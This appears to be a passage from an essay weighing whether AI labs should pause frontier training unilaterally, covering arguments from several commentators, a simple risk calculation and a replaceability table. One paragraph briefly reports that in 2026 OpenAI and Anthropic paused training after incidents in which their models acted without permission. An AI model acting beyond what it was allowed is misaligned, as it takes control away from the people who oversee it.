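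A trailing company can replace the leader if it can soon train an equally strong model. How soon depends on the leader's advantage, which CA23 expects to be under a month in Anthropic's case. If that is right and no rival changes its plans, a permanent halt by Anthropic would delay the strongest models by less than a month. The halt would also end Anthropic's chance to study dangerous models before anyone else had them, though that chance would have lasted less than a month. A small lead therefore makes both stopping alone and Plan C less useful.

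Alexander defends his position with comparisons in a reply on X, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). He hates war but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender, and he dislikes American party politics but wouldn't ask the better party's candidates to drop out. The AI race differs from an election, which fills a fixed number of seats, because the arrival date of superintelligence isn't fixed and an extra company may bring it forward. Pace's own comparisons stress that the safer competitor is dangerous too. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that has stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them.

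In Pace's example, the government is strong enough to stop both groups, which assumes away Alexander's main worry. Alexander uses examples where the other side can't be stopped. Their underlying disagreement is about whether rivals would continue, and an analogy can't provide evidence about that.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, raises a different objection in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He sees little practical difference between Plan C and openly nationalist plans for winning the AI race. In each, a group decides that it is the good side and must therefore build powerful AI first. Buterin would rather judge a strategy by what happens if everyone adopts it. If several companies adopt Plan C, each becomes the competitor that justifies the others' hurry. Each can truthfully say that the race would continue without it, even if stopping together would end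 the race.

Alexander replied that he supports bargaining first. He wants everyone, including governments, to agree on a pause. If that fails, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to agree among themselves. He objects only to demanding that one side surrender after bargaining has failed. That narrows the dispute to what a company should do when it can't tell whether others would join.

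Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, offers a plan for that case in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). He thinks Alexander attacks a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading lab announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It moves the staff to alignment and products instead of laying them off. If other companies don't pause, it resumes training.

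The lab can define the pause in terms of its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition that fits every company, and it can adjust the terms as others join. Irving also disputes that persuading companies to promise "we will pause if you do" must be easier than persuading one simply to pause. Such a promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies seldom do.

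The value of a pause depends on what rivals do. Let *r* be the chance that one lab's pause leads the others to pause, *B* the reduction in the risk of catastrophe if they do, and *C* the increase in risk if they don't. Assuming they would not have paused otherwise, the pause lowers the risk on average if

*r* × *B* > (1 − *r*) × *C*

which means that *r* must be greater than *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*). Suppose a general pause would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and a careful lab that stopped for good would raise it by 5 points if nobody followed. Stopping is then worthwhile only if the chance that others follow is above 20 percent. If a lab that resumes after a few months would raise the risk by only half a point, that chance needs to be just 2.4 percent.

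Someone in a forum discussion asked opponents of pausing to put numbers like these on their view, and gave the example that one lab's pause might raise the chance of a global pause by 3 percentage points. With the invented figures above, an opponent who accepted that estimate should still reject a permanent halt but support a short, conditional one. That result could easily change, because rivals who know the lab will resume have a reason to wait until it does, so a conditional pause may be less likely to persuade them. The lab also has to decide what counts as others pausing, and it is hard to tell from outside whether they have.

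There is little direct evidence on whether rivals would follow. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. By Nolan's account both were also working on stronger models, and OpenAI began training one on August 28. Each company was responding to its own problems, and neither publicly offered to stay stopped if others joined, so the pauses don't test Irving's plan. They do show that a company can interrupt training without collapsing.

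Mowshowitz accepts Alexander's point that a global pause probably won't happen and that many good outcomes depend on the fallback plan. He still expects that moderate calls to stop would help both plans, though he is unsure how much they would affect the fallback, and even in which direction. Such calls could plausibly help by making it easier for a careful company to justify a delay to its investors.

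### Applying the discount to both sides

Discounting only a lab's harms or only its benefits is similar to measuring the harms against one baseline and the benefits against another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab does 100 units of harm by speeding AI up and 40 units of good, on the same scale, through its safety work.

| Share that others would have done anyway | Remaining harm | Remaining good | Net effect |
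|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | −60 |
| 90% of both | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| 90% of the harm only | 10 | 40 | +30 |
| 90% of the good only | 100 | 4 | −96 |

Discounting a lab's harm and its safety work equally for replaceability makes the lab matter less but can't turn a harmful lab into a beneficial one. To argue that replaceability makes the lab beneficial, a defender has to show that others would have replaced a larger share of the harm than of the safety work.

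The two discounts can reasonably differ. Companies that worry little about catastrophe still want stronger models, so they would probably replace more of the capabilities work than of the research on distant dangers. But they also want models that follow instructions, so they would pay for much of the alignment work on current products.

The same test applies to Halberstadt's advice, which depends on whoever would otherwise take the job caring less about catastrophe. That is believable at a company to which few worried people apply, but less so at Anthropic, given the concern, which Carlsmith takes seriously, that the company already attracts too much of the field's safety talent. The next candidate for an alignment job there may well be just as worried. If so, Anthropic would lose little if someone declined the job, and that person could contribute more at a government institute that struggles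 to recruit.

Even if a lab's harm is entirely replaceable, its leaders may be able to change that. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) describes lab leaders' usual excuse as a belief that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. He isn't sure what the right thing to do is in that position, but he is confident that anyone who takes on building superintelligence also takes on a greater duty to do everything they can "to *change the circumstances*".

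Someone who says they would not build dangerous AI if others weren't building it is saying they would prefer a world in which nobody built it. They should therefore want an agreement to stop, tell governments plainly how large they think the danger is, and accept rules that take away their lead. If they do none of this, others have reason to doubt that the race is their real motive.

How much the duty demands depends on the person's power. A junior engineer can sign a letter or refuse a task, but is right to think that this will hardly affect the race. The head of a leading lab can offer rivals terms, call for laws and delay a training run, and other labs are largely referring to that lab's actions when they say the race is inevitable. Altman at least promised to support regulation in his 2015 email, and Amodei has called for a slower pace since September 2026. Soares argues that Anthropic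 still falls short of what its leaders' own beliefs require. He says that when Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in a September 2026 interview whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject.
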